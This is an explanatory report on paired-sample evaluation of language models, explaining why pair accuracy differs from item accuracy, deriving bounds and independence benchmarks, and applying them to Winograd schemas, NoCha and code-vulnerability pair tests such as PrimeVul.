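# Paired-sample evaluation of language models: why requiring both answers to be correct changes the score

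## What a paired test is and how it is scored

A paired test of a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and respond to text) consists of pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair differ by a few words and have different answers, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Researchers build such tests because a model can often answer a single question correctly by relying on some feature of the text that happens to correlate with the right answer. It is harder to get both questions right this way.

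The best-known example is a pair of sentences about a trophy. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) used this pair, with "big" instead of "large," in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* to introduce a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. They thought nobody could reliably get such sentences right without knowing something about how objects fit into containers.

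An *item* is one question with one correct answer, so the trophy twins make two items. They form a *contrastive pair*, meaning two items that differ slightly and have different correct answers. An *equivalent pair* is two wordings of one problem, with the same correct answer. The trophy sentence and its past-tense version ("didn't fit", "was too large") would form an equivalent pair, since the trophy is what is too large in both. *Item accuracy* is the share of items that a model answers correctly. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it answers both items correctly.

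The two scores can be very different for the same answers. Here are four invented contrastive pairs and an imaginary model's answers to them. In each pair, the correct answer is yes for one item and no for the other.

| Pair | Correct answer: yes | Correct answer: no | Model's answers | Items right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A jug holds one litre. Can it take all the water from a full half-litre bottle? | A jug holds one litre. Can it take all the water from a full two-litre bottle? | yes, no | 2 | both correct |
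| 2 | The shop opens at nine. Ana came at ten. Did she come after opening time? | The shop opens at nine. Ana came at eight. Did she come after opening time? | yes, yes | 1 | both flagged |
| 3 | Tom is older than Raj. Is Raj the younger? | Tom is younger than Raj. Is Raj the younger? | no, no | 1 | both cleared |
| 4 | All the seats in row three are taken. Is the first seat in row three taken? | None of the seats in row three are taken. Is the first seat in row three taken? | no, yes | 0 | reversed |

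By item, the model has four right out of eight, or 50%. By pair, it has one out of four, or 25%.

The last column gives the *four pair outcomes*, the only possible results when a model answers yes or no to each item in a contrastive pair. "Flagged" and "cleared" come from code security, where yes means "this code has a flaw". A model that says yes to both items has flagged both, and one that says no to both has cleared both. "Reversed" means that the model got both items wrong. The whole gap between 50% and 25% comes from pairs 2 and 3, because pairs 1 and 4 score the same whether items or pairs are counted. A model that gives the same answer to both items gets exactly one right, so it earns half the item credit and no pair credit.

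Now suppose a second model says yes to all eight items. It also gets four right, one in each pair, so its item accuracy is the same 50%, but its pair accuracy is zero. *MetaVul* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws with language models, notes the same result for a detector that flags both the flawed code and its repaired version. Such a detector misses no flaws and gets 50% accuracy, but its pair accuracy is zero.

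### From Winograd's twins to code, novels and pictures

The Winograd Schema Challenge is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis includes a pair of sentences in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Levesque and colleagues built their test from such pairs but did not propose scoring it by pair. The tester would give the program one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, and the program's score would be the share of these sentences it got right.

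Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain why testers pick one sentence from each pair at random. Any clue that does not depend on the changed word points to the same noun in both twins, so it must be wrong for one of them. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun therefore has an even chance on every schema, and on a long test it should score near 50%, no better than guessing. Picking at random keeps such a program from raising its average score, but it does much less to validate any single answer. If a program has seen only the "small" sentence and chosen the suitcase, the tester has to ask the "large" version too to find out whether it would have chosen the suitcase for both.

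By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, with each sentence scored separately. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) then defined "pair accuracy" as the proportion of pairs of twin sentences in which both are answered correctly. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues adopted the same scoring in *Back to Square One* (2021), which lowered one strong model's score by about ten points. They also generalized the rule so that a group of similar items gets the score of its lowest-scoring member. When answers are simply right or wrong, a group gets credit only if every answer is right, but the rule also works when answers are graded on a scale, as in translation.

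Image researchers had used paired scoring earlier. For *Yin and Yang* (2015), workers changed clipart scenes as little as they could to switch the answer to a question, such as "Is the TV on?", between yes and no. Most of the results score each scene separately, but in one experiment a model got credit only if it answered the question correctly for both scenes. A model that received the question without the picture had to give the same answer for both scenes, so it scored zero by pair, although it scored 63% to 66% by item. The best model with access to the picture scored 74.7% by item and 34.7% by pair. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the item measure gave partial credit where human answerers had disagreed and the pair experiment left out scenes with doubtful labels, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of forty points.

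The same scoring was also called "consistency". In *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017), systems judge each sentence against four images, and consistency is the proportion of sentences for which a system is right about all four. The paper's best system reached 84.0% accuracy and 65.0% consistency on the public test set. According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), NLVR2, a test with about 107,000 examples of sentences about photographs, also has a consistency measure.

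Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended for datasets in general a technique that particular tests had already used. They argued that people who make a dataset should alter their own test items by hand, in small ways that typically change the correct answer. A *contrast set* is the resulting cluster of items around one original. In their leading example, the original sentence says that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image, which is true of the photographs beside it. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. They made contrast sets for ten datasets, from film reviews to reading comprehension, and found that models scored lower on the altered items. A model has "contrast consistency" on a set when it is right about every element in it. A contrast set can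 have any number of elements, and a contrastive pair is the smallest set that allows a contrast.

Contrast sets differ from *adversarial examples*, in which someone alters the input to make the model change its answer even though the correct answer stays the same. An adversarial example and its original form what this report calls an equivalent pair, which the attacker has chosen because the model fails on it.

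Johnson and Marasović (2023) note in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* that the field uses "consistency" for several different things. They define it as the proportion of bundles (their word for such groups of items) in which a model labels every instance correctly. Another meaning is giving the same answer twice. The 2020 Winograd paper calls this "stability" and measures it as the share of reworded sentences for which the model keeps its original choice, whether or not that choice was right. A model that gives the same answer to both items in a contrastive pair must get at least one wrong. "Pair accuracy" is therefore the safer name for the all-correct score, because it can't be mistaken for a measure of repeated answers.

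Code security is now one of the main uses of paired tests. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced PrimeVul in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. It is a collection of program functions with and without vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Part of the collection pairs vulnerable functions with the same functions after a programmer fixed them. The two versions in a pair share at least 80% of their text, and the fix is often just an added check or a different buffer size. The model must flag the first version as vulnerable but not the second. The paper also defines the four outcomes in the table above, which show how a model fails as well as how often.

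Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,000 pairs of this kind. It got both functions right in 17.7% of pairs, flagged both in 53.3%, cleared both in 27.1% and reversed them in 1.9%. Its item accuracy was therefore 57.9%, which is the 17.7% plus half of the 80.4% of pairs in which it gave both functions the same answer. From the same set of answers, the model is right on more than half of the functions but fails on about four pairs out of five. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) reports both kinds of score, and *MetaVul* uses pair accuracy as the target of an automated search for better ways of applying a model to the task.

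*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) presents NoCha, a paired test for long texts. People who had read recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Each pair has one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The model receives the entire book and a single claim at a time, and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Such scores should be compared with the *chance level*, the score expected from a stated kind of guessing. Flipping a fair coin for each claim would label about half the claims correctly but only about a quarter of the pairs, so the chance level for NoCha is 25%. Every openly downloadable model in the study scored below that.

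Paired tests are also used with images. Kocijan and colleagues list Winoground as a descendant of the Winograd twins. It uses two pictures and two captions that differ only in word order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding plants" and "plants surrounding a lightbulb". *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) extends all-correct scoring to models that generate images. The model must produce an object in each of two states, such as a car in each of two colours, and the pair succeeds only if both states do. In the car example, a state succeeds if, in at least two of three attempts, two of three judges see the intended colour and two of three agree that there is a car.

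### Construction, presentation and scoring

The word "paired" can refer to any of three decisions in designing a test of this sort. *Construction* is whether the items come in pairs and, if so, whether the pairs are contrastive or equivalent. *Presentation* is how the items are given to the model. In *separate presentation* each item has its own prompt (the text a model receives as input), and in *joint presentation* both items appear in one prompt. *Scoring* is whether points are given by item or by pair. One decision does not determine the others. The original Winograd challenge is paired only in construction, because the program receives only one twin from each pair and is scored only on that one.

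Researchers later mostly used the Winograd sentences with separate presentation and item scoring. Elazar and colleagues observe that the usual evaluation scores each twin on its own, even though both are in the set. NoCha combines separate presentation with pair scoring. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) also presents the NoCha statements separately, with one per prompt for the model to judge true or false.

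*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) gives an example of joint presentation with pair scoring. The models it tests listen to speech and judge whether a reply suits the speaker's tone. In one condition, the model hears two recordings, sees two replies and must match each reply to its recording. Because there are two of each, the model gets either both matches right or both wrong. In the ordinary condition, the model hears one recording and picks between the two replies. The paper calls this second condition "pairwise", even though it uses only one recording.

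Joint presentation with item scoring is the unusual combination, and the clearest example comes from a related task. In *MENLO* (2025), a model acting as a judge reads two responses to a request in one prompt and grades each on a five-point scale, so each grade can be marked right or wrong on its own. The two responses are not a contrastive pair, since both may deserve the same grade, but the same layout could be used for two functions or two claims, with each verdict scored separately.

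In a *forced choice*, the model sees both items together and must say which one has a given property. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions and their meanings, uses this format for chat models. The prompt contains two sentences labelled A and B, and the model picks the likelier one. One pick settles both items, so item scoring and pair scoring give the same result. Because the model cannot give both items the same label, it either gets both right or reverses them, and the pair accuracy expected from random guessing rises from 25% to 50%. A pair accuracy of 50% is therefore at chance in a forced choice, but twice chance when the model can give both items the same label.

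A prompt can also contain two items without presenting a test pair jointly. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), the prompt can include complete pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions as worked examples with known answers. The function under test comes from a different pair, and the researchers exclude from the evaluation every pair they have used as an example, so the prompt never contains the tested function's partner.

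The words "pairwise" and "paired" also have two unrelated uses in this literature. "Pairwise" evaluation often means that a judge picks the better of two responses to one question. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), for example, a model reads two solutions and replies "A", "B" or "TIE". In statistics, a "paired" test compares two models on the same questions. Cichoń and Dmitruk use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test pairs, to check whether one model really ranks above another.

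## How item accuracy limits pair accuracy

Item accuracy (*a*) is the share of pairs with both items right plus half the share with exactly one right. Pair accuracy (*P*) counts only the pairs with both items right, so the gap between the two scores is half the share of pairs with exactly one right.

Suppose a model gets 75% of the items right on a test of 100 pairs, so 50 of its 200 answers are wrong. Pair accuracy is highest, at 75%, when the wrong answers fall two to a pair and affect only 25 pairs. It is lowest, at 50%, when they fall in 50 different pairs. Any model with 75% item accuracy therefore has a pair accuracy between 50% and 75%.

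The same reasoning works for any item accuracy. A test of *n* pairs has 2*n*(1 − *a*) wrong answers. Each of them spoils at most one pair, so the share of pairs that survive is at least 1 − 2(1 − *a*), which equals 2*a* − 1. When item accuracy is below 50% this number is negative, and the lower limit is zero. *P* can't exceed *a*, because the gap between them is half a share of the pairs and a share can't be negative. So:

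max(0, 2*a* − 1) ≤ *P* ≤ *a*

Johnson and Marasović derive the same limits using counts of items and pairs. The limits depend only on whether each answer is correct, so they hold for both contrastive and equivalent pairs, with any number of answer choices.

Claude Opus 4.8's pair accuracy in code security was close to the lower limit set by its item accuracy. It judged 57.9% of functions correctly, so its pair accuracy had to be at least 15.8%, and Cichoń and Dmitruk measured 17.7%. The difference of 1.9 points is the share of pairs that the model reversed, judging both functions incorrectly. Pair accuracy is above the limit because two errors in the same pair make only one pair fail.

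Knowing the accuracy on each side of the test narrows the range further. In code security, one side consists of the flawed functions and the other of the repaired ones. If the two accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then *a* is their average. Jiang and Zhai (2026) prove in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that *P* can take any value from *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and no value outside that range. The lower limit is the same as before, but the upper limit can be much smaller. A model that is right about 95% of flawed functions and 55% of repaired ones has an item accuracy of 75%, but its pair accuracy cannot exceed 55%.

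### Independent answers as a benchmark

Within these limits, *P* depends on how often the right answers fall in the same pairs. Let *X* be 1 if the model is right about the item on one side of a pair and 0 if it is wrong, and let *Y* be the same for the other side. The product *XY* is 1 only when both are right, so *P* is the average of *XY* over all pairs. The *covariance* of two quantities, which measures whether they tend to be high together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It follows that:

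*P* = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + Cov(*X*, *Y*)

If being right about one item makes the model neither more nor less likely to be right about the other, the covariance is zero and *P* is *a*₁ × *a*₂. If the two accuracies are also equal, *P* is *a*². An item accuracy of 75% then gives a pair accuracy of 56.25%. Out of 100 pairs, the model would get both items right in about 56, only one right in 37 or 38, and neither right in about 6.

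| Item accuracy | Lowest possible pair accuracy | Pair accuracy if independent (*a*²) | Highest possible pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 56.25% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |

When item accuracy is high, the benchmark *a*² is much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one. At 95% item accuracy, a model's pair accuracy can fall below *a*² by at most a quarter of a percentage point. A very accurate model may still tend to answer both items the same way, but this would barely lower its pair accuracy.

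When the two sides have different accuracies, their product is smaller than *a*² by a quarter of the squared difference. For the model with 95% on one side and 55% on the other, the expected pair accuracy under independence is 52.25% instead of 56.25%. Many papers report only the overall item accuracy, so *a*² is often the only baseline a reader can calculate.

### Why scores land above or below the benchmark

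When the two items in a pair are presented separately, the answer to one can't influence the answer to the other. If the model has chances *p* and *q* of answering them correctly, its chance of getting both right is *p* × *q*, and the expected pair accuracy is the average of *p* × *q* over all pairs. The covariance then comes entirely from how *p* and *q* vary together from pair to pair.

Pairs usually differ in difficulty, and this raises *P*. Suppose a model is certain to get every item right in half the pairs and has a 50% chance on each item in the other half. Its item accuracy is 75%. It gets both items right in all of the easy pairs and a quarter of the hard ones, so its pair accuracy is 62.5%, more than six points above *a*². In general, if the two items in each pair are equally hard, *P* exceeds *a*² by the variance of *p*. This happens even if the model doesn't connect the two items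 in any way.

Software engineers met the same arithmetic in the 1980s, with two programs in place of the two items in a paired test. To guard against programming errors, they had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions side by side, hoping that one would work where another failed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review the results in *Modelling software design diversity*. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million test cases and failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985. If some inputs are harder than others, programmers who never communicate will still tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs, and the tendency grows as difficulty varies more. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with programs written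 by AI agents and finds 429 coincident failures in a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

*The Retry Tax* (2026) has a similar example in which an AI agent gets a second attempt at any task it fails. If it has a 50% chance of success on every task, both attempts fail on 25% of tasks, so it completes 75%. If its average chance is still 50% but some tasks are easier than others, both attempts fail on 41%, so it completes only 59%. The second attempt helps less because the tasks left over from the first are mostly hard ones.

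The effect is weaker when the two items are hard for different reasons. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods, and finds that their programs fail together less often. By the same logic, a pair should raise *P* less when its items require different skills than when they require the same one.

In contrastive pairs, there is also a force in the other direction, because a model may well give both items the same answer. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of saying yes to either item. It is then right 80% of the time on the item where yes is correct and 20% of the time on its partner, so it gets both right in 16% of such pairs. Its item accuracy on them is 50%, and *a*² would be 25%. (The next section develops this into a model of guessing at a fixed rate.)

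Repeating an answer has the opposite effect in equivalent pairs, where it makes both items right or both wrong. In Jiang and Zhai's test, which uses such pairs, a model reads a shuffled list of comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and must say whether the person at one end of a line is in front of the person at the other. A second version rewords some comparisons ("Bob is behind Amy") without changing the answer. The lines have between 4 and 1,024 people, and models generally do worse on longer ones, so difficulty varies too. GPT-4.1-mini got about 73.7% of items right overall. If its results on the two items in a pair were independent, its pair accuracy would be 54%, but it was 59.9%.

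*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, September 2026) reports unusually complete figures for contrastive pairs. Dokme and Heck wrote 480 pairs of short dialogues about bookings that mention two possible values for one detail, such as a restaurant's price range. The two dialogues in a pair contain the same values and differ only in a final cue that determines which value now applies. The model has to choose the right value in both. Dokme and Heck tested eight openly downloadable models, all released in 2024 or early 2025. The lowest possible score and *a*² in the table are calculated from each model's item accuracy.

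| Model | Item accuracy | Lowest possible pair accuracy | *a*² | Measured pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-IT | 43.4% | 0% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-8B-IT | 46.3% | 0% | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| OLMo-7B-IT | 46.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B-IT | 58.0% | 16.0% | 33.6% | 25.8% |
| OLMo-32B-IT | 68.9% | 37.8% | 47.5% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-72B-IT | 75.6% | 51.2% | 57.2% | 59.8% |
| Mistral-24B-IT | 78.4% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 58.8% |
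| Llama-70B-IT | 84.2% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 72.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the paper calls Qwen-7B-IT, got both items right in only 13 of the 480 pairs. If its results on the two items had been independent, it would have gotten both right in about 90. It got exactly one item right in 391 pairs, as happens when a model chooses the same value in both dialogues. Llama-8B-IT's item accuracy is only three percentage points higher, but its pair accuracy is almost eight times as high. OLMo-7B-IT matches Llama-8B-IT's item accuracy but has less than half its pair accuracy.

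Pair accuracy is clearly below *a*² for Qwen-7B-IT, OLMo-7B-IT, Mistral-7B-IT and OLMo-32B-IT. For the other four models, *a*² lies within the study's 95% interval for pair accuracy. Those four may still not answer the two items independently, because differences in difficulty may be raising their pair accuracy while repeated answers lower it by a similar amount.

A guesser with no knowledge can also score above *a*² if it always gives opposite answers to the two items in a contrastive pair. It gets both items right in half the pairs, as in a forced choice, which is the highest pair accuracy possible with 50% item accuracy. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what language models represent internally before they choose, originally counted a pair as a success if both predictions were right and took 25% as the chance level. In simulations with opposite predictions and no information, pair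 success reached 50%, and the statistical test wrongly reported a signal every time. The study switched to scoring single predictions against a chance level of 50%, which reduced the rate of false signals to between 2% and 2.5%.

### Groups of more than two items

When a test applies all-correct scoring to groups of *k* items, each wrong answer still spoils at most one group, but there are now *k* times as many items as groups. The share of groups with every item right, *G*, therefore has these limits:

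max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *a*)) ≤ *G* ≤ *a*

If the answers are independent and all items are equally hard, *G* equals *a*ᵏ. With 90% item accuracy and groups of four, this gives 65.6%, within a possible range of 60% to 90%. With groups of ten, it gives about 35%, and the lower limit drops to zero. A model with high item accuracy can therefore have a low all-correct score on large groups, even if it has no systematic bias.

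The 2017 system that judged each sentence against four images got 84.0% of items right, and got all four items right for 65.0% of sentences. With that item accuracy, the group score could have been anywhere from 36% to 84%, and it would have been about 50% if the system's errors had been independent. Its right answers were concentrated in certain sentences, as one would expect if some sentences were easier for the system than others.

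### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović turned the comparison with independence into a score they call *relative consistency*. A model's total number of correct answers could be distributed over the test in many ways. Relative consistency is the share of all these possible arrangements with no more fully correct pairs than the model got.

Suppose there are *n* pairs and the model gave *r* right answers. The number of arrangements with exactly *c* fully correct pairs is:

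C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *r* − 2*c*) × 2^(*r* − 2*c*)

C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things out of *n*, here the fully correct pairs. These pairs contain 2*c* of the right answers. The remaining *r* − 2*c* must go into different pairs, since two in the same pair would make another fully correct one. C(*n* − *c*, *r* − 2*c*) counts the ways to choose those pairs, and the power of two counts the ways to choose which item in each is right. Dividing by C(2*n*, *r*), the number of ways to place *r* right answers among 2*n* items, gives the probability of exactly *c* correct pairs. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for the model's own *c* and every smaller number.

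The imaginary model in this report's first table answered four of eight items correctly and got one of the four pairs fully right. Four right answers can be placed among eight items in 70 ways, of which 16 give no fully correct pair, 48 give one and 6 give two. The model's relative consistency is 64 out of 70, or 91%, which is high mostly because it counts the 48 arrangements that tie with the model. The second imaginary model, which said yes to everything and got no pair right, has a relative consistency of 16 out of 70, or 23%.

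Ties matter less on longer tests. Johnson and Marasović compare two models on 100 pairs. One has 65% item accuracy, 45% pair accuracy and 93.0% relative consistency. The other has 75% item accuracy, 55% pair accuracy and 37.1% relative consistency. If each model's correct answers were placed at random, the less accurate model would get about 42 pairs right on average, and the more accurate model about 56. The less accurate model's 45 correct pairs are therefore above expectation, while the more accurate model's 55 are slightly below. Johnson and Marasović would still choose the more accurate model for practical use. Relative consistency is meant for other comparisons, such as which of two training methods makes a model more likely to get whole pairs right at a given accuracy.

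Johnson and Marasović also calculated relative consistency for results published by Gardner and colleagues. A system that analyses the grammar of sentences and a reading-comprehension model had nearly the same pair accuracy, 17.3% and 17.6%. The grammar system had an item accuracy of 55.3% and a relative consistency of almost zero, while the reading model had an item accuracy of only 40.1% and a relative consistency of 97.8%. The item accuracies are approximate because Johnson and Marasović had to average separate figures for original and altered items.

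The formula treats every arrangement of right answers as equally likely, which assumes that all items are equally difficult. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that this is not true in practice. When some pairs are easier than others, right answers collect in the easier pairs even if the model answers every item independently. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering each item correctly in half the pairs and a 40% chance in the other half. Its item accuracy would be 65%, like that of the less accurate model in their example, but it could expect 48 or 49 correct pairs out of 100, and with 48 its relative consistency would be above 99%. If their test had this mixture of difficulties, a model with 45 correct pairs would have slightly fewer than expected from independent answers, even though its relative consistency is 93.0%.

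Relative consistency also reaches its maximum too easily on large tests. Johnson and Marasović recalculated results from a 2021 study in which Dua and colleagues tried different ways of training a reading model, with a test of 844 pairs. The best method raised item accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and pair accuracy from 52.1% to 64.7%. Relative consistency was 100.0% before and after, so it did not reflect the drop in the margin over *a*² from 8.9 points to 6.0.

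Johnson and Marasović also give formulas for larger groups, but generally advise against using such groups, because a model that does well on two of the items is likely to get a high score for the whole group even if it doesn't handle the others consistently. They recommend pairs in which one item has the feature of interest and the other lacks it.

### How much of the fall describes the model

Pair accuracy is almost always lower than item accuracy, since the two are equal only if no pair has exactly one right answer. If errors are scattered independently across items, the gap is *a* − *a*², where *a* is item accuracy. This is 25 points at 50% item accuracy and 9 points at 90%, so the gap can shrink as a model becomes more accurate, even if it handles pairs no differently. The difference between pair accuracy *P* and the benchmark *a*² is a better indicator of how the model handles pairs.

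*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to compare vision models with people. Two accurate observers will both be right about most items even if they have nothing else in common, so their raw overlap mostly reflects their accuracies. The overlap beyond what independence predicts shows whether they find the same items hard. The image model SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its correct answers had a correlation of only 0.53 with per-item human accuracy, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

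In Dokme and Heck's test, Llama-70B-IT's pair accuracy is 12.1 points lower than its item accuracy. Errors scattered at random would produce a gap of 13.3 points, so they are enough to explain this one. Qwen-7B-IT's gap is 40.7 points, and random errors account for only 24.6 of them. An obvious possible explanation for the other 16.1 points is that the model often chooses the same value in both dialogues.

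Claude Opus 4.8's pair accuracy is 40.2 points below its item accuracy. Scattered errors account for 24.4 of those points, and we can divide the remaining 15.8 further using the four pair outcomes. The model was right about 71.0% of the flawed functions (those in pairs where it got both right or flagged both) and 44.8% of the repaired ones. This general lean towards "vulnerable" lowers the independence benchmark by 1.7 points. The other 14.1 points are negative covariance. Wrong labels may contribute to it, because they can cause one of two right answers to be marked wrong. But a model would produce the same pattern if it called some functions vulnerable and others safe, and usually gave the same verdict after the repair.

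## Giving the same answer to both items

The simplest way for a model to ignore a repair is to guess at a fixed rate. Suppose it flags each function, flawed or repaired, independently with probability *p*. It then flags both functions in a pair with probability *p*² and clears both with probability (1 − *p*)². It gets both right, flagging the flawed function and clearing the repaired one, with probability *p*(1 − *p*). It reverses the pair, clearing the flawed function and flagging the repaired one, with the same probability.

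Many papers on vulnerability detection report an F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged functions that are flawed) and *recall* (the share of flawed functions that the model flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are fairly high. Half the functions in a paired test are flawed, so a fixed-rate guesser has a precision of 50% however many functions it flags. Its recall equals the rate at which it flags functions, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* ÷ (1 + 2*p*), which rises as it flags more functions.

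| Flag probability | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both correct | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 9% | 9% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 16% | 16% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

Flipping a coin for each item gets both answers right in 25% of pairs on average, and no other fixed rate of guessing does better. Flagging every item instead raises F1 from 0.50 to 0.67 but lowers pair accuracy to zero, because each pair contains one item that should not be flagged.

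This happens with real detectors too. *VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CodeBERT, a small code model, after training on PrimeVul's pairs. CodeBERT flagged both functions in all 435 test pairs, so its F1 was 0.67 and its pair accuracy was zero. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate system that got 122 of the 435 pairs right but had a lower F1, 0.54.

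The *net score* is the both-correct rate minus the reversed rate. A fixed-rate guesser has an expected net score of zero at every value of *p*, because on average it reverses as many pairs as it gets right. The net score also equals recall minus the *false-positive rate*, which here is the share of repaired functions that the model flags. Pairs in which the model flags both functions add equally to both rates and cancel out.

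In a test of contrastive pairs with yes/no labels, the net score equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is item accuracy. A pair with two identical answers always has one right and one wrong, so only correct and reversed pairs can move item accuracy away from 50%. The net score is also the lower limit on pair accuracy from the previous section. Unlike item accuracy, pair accuracy also reflects how often the model gives the two functions different answers.

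### GPT-4 and the coin

When Ding and colleagues introduced PrimeVul in 2024, they tested GPT-4 on the dataset's pairs and had it write out its reasoning before each verdict. GPT-4 got both functions right in 12.94% of pairs, while random guessing did so in 22.70%. They concluded that GPT-4 was no better than random guessing.

GPT-4 scored below the coin because it usually gave both functions the same answer. It flagged both in 54.26% of pairs and cleared both in 24.47%, almost four pairs out of five in total, whereas a coin would give the same answer in half. When GPT-4 did give different answers, it was right more often than not. It reversed 8.33% of pairs, compared with 24.65% for the random guesses, and its net score was 4.6 points, compared with −2.0 for the guesses.

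Written reasoning helped. With two worked examples instead, GPT-4 got only 5.14% of pairs right and gave both functions the same answer in 93%.

Smaller models had the opposite bias after training on the full PrimeVul collection, which has about 32 safe functions for every vulnerable one. They labeled both functions safe in 84% to 88% of pairs. Their item accuracy on the full test set was about 97%, because nearly all the functions in it are safe, but they got only 1% to 3% of pairs right.

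### Sixty-eight models on the same pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk (September 2026) measured this tendency in many more models. They used five published sets of pairs (PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul and SecLLMHolmes) and a pooled set of 5,705 pairs. The pooled set combines PrimeVul pairs, pairs from flaws found by automated testing of open-source software, and pairs the researchers extracted from security fixes. All its functions are written in C or C++.

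Seven commercial models available online took all six tests, with up to 200 pairs from each published set and 1,000 from the pooled set. Another 61 openly downloadable models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, took only the 1,000-pair test. Each prompt contained one function, whereas tests such as TREAT show both versions together. Models were told to write either "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable" on the first line, followed by a short justification. Each model answered three times per function, and the majority verdict counted.

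Across 42 results (seven models on six tests), F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the results in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Its rank correlation with pair accuracy was only 0.16 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.46). F1 therefore largely reflects how freely a model flags code and is a poor guide to how many pairs it gets right. Item accuracy doesn't have this fault in a balanced test, because a guesser that flags at a fixed rate scores 50% whatever that rate is.

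Four of the models show how much the choice of score matters. These are their results on the 1,000 pooled pairs:

| Model | F1 | Pair accuracy | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
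| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 and the lowest pair accuracy. Its F1 is only slightly above the 0.667 it would get by flagging every function. Grok 4.3 gets a quarter of the pairs right, but its F1 is 0.667 to three decimal places, so F1 alone can't distinguish it from a detector that flags every function.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has a higher pair accuracy than Opus 4.8 but a lower net score. It gives the two functions different answers in 31.9% of pairs, compared with 19.6% for Opus. When the answers differ, Opus has them the right way round 90% of the time and Qwen3-8B 65%. Some of Qwen3-8B's correct pairs are probably lucky guesses, and subtracting the reversed pairs roughly corrects for them.

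The models' ranking varies by test. Averaged over all six tests, Grok 4.3 and Opus 4.8 both have a net score of 11.4 points, Qwen3-8B has 9.0 and GPT-5.2 has 5.6. Many differences between neighbouring models are small enough that the choice of pairs could explain them.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also checked whether the low scores came from how they ran the test. They had three other models read each analysis and decide what verdict it reached, instead of relying on the verdict line. This changed pair accuracy by a median of 0.1 points, but a few models' scores changed a lot. A modified version of gpt-oss-20b had written "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs, even when its analysis pointed the other way, and its pair accuracy rose from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%. Under the limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) in PrimeVul's released settings, GPT-5.2 often ran out of room before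 giving a verdict. On 90 pairs, raising the limit to 32,768 tokens increased its pair accuracy by 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

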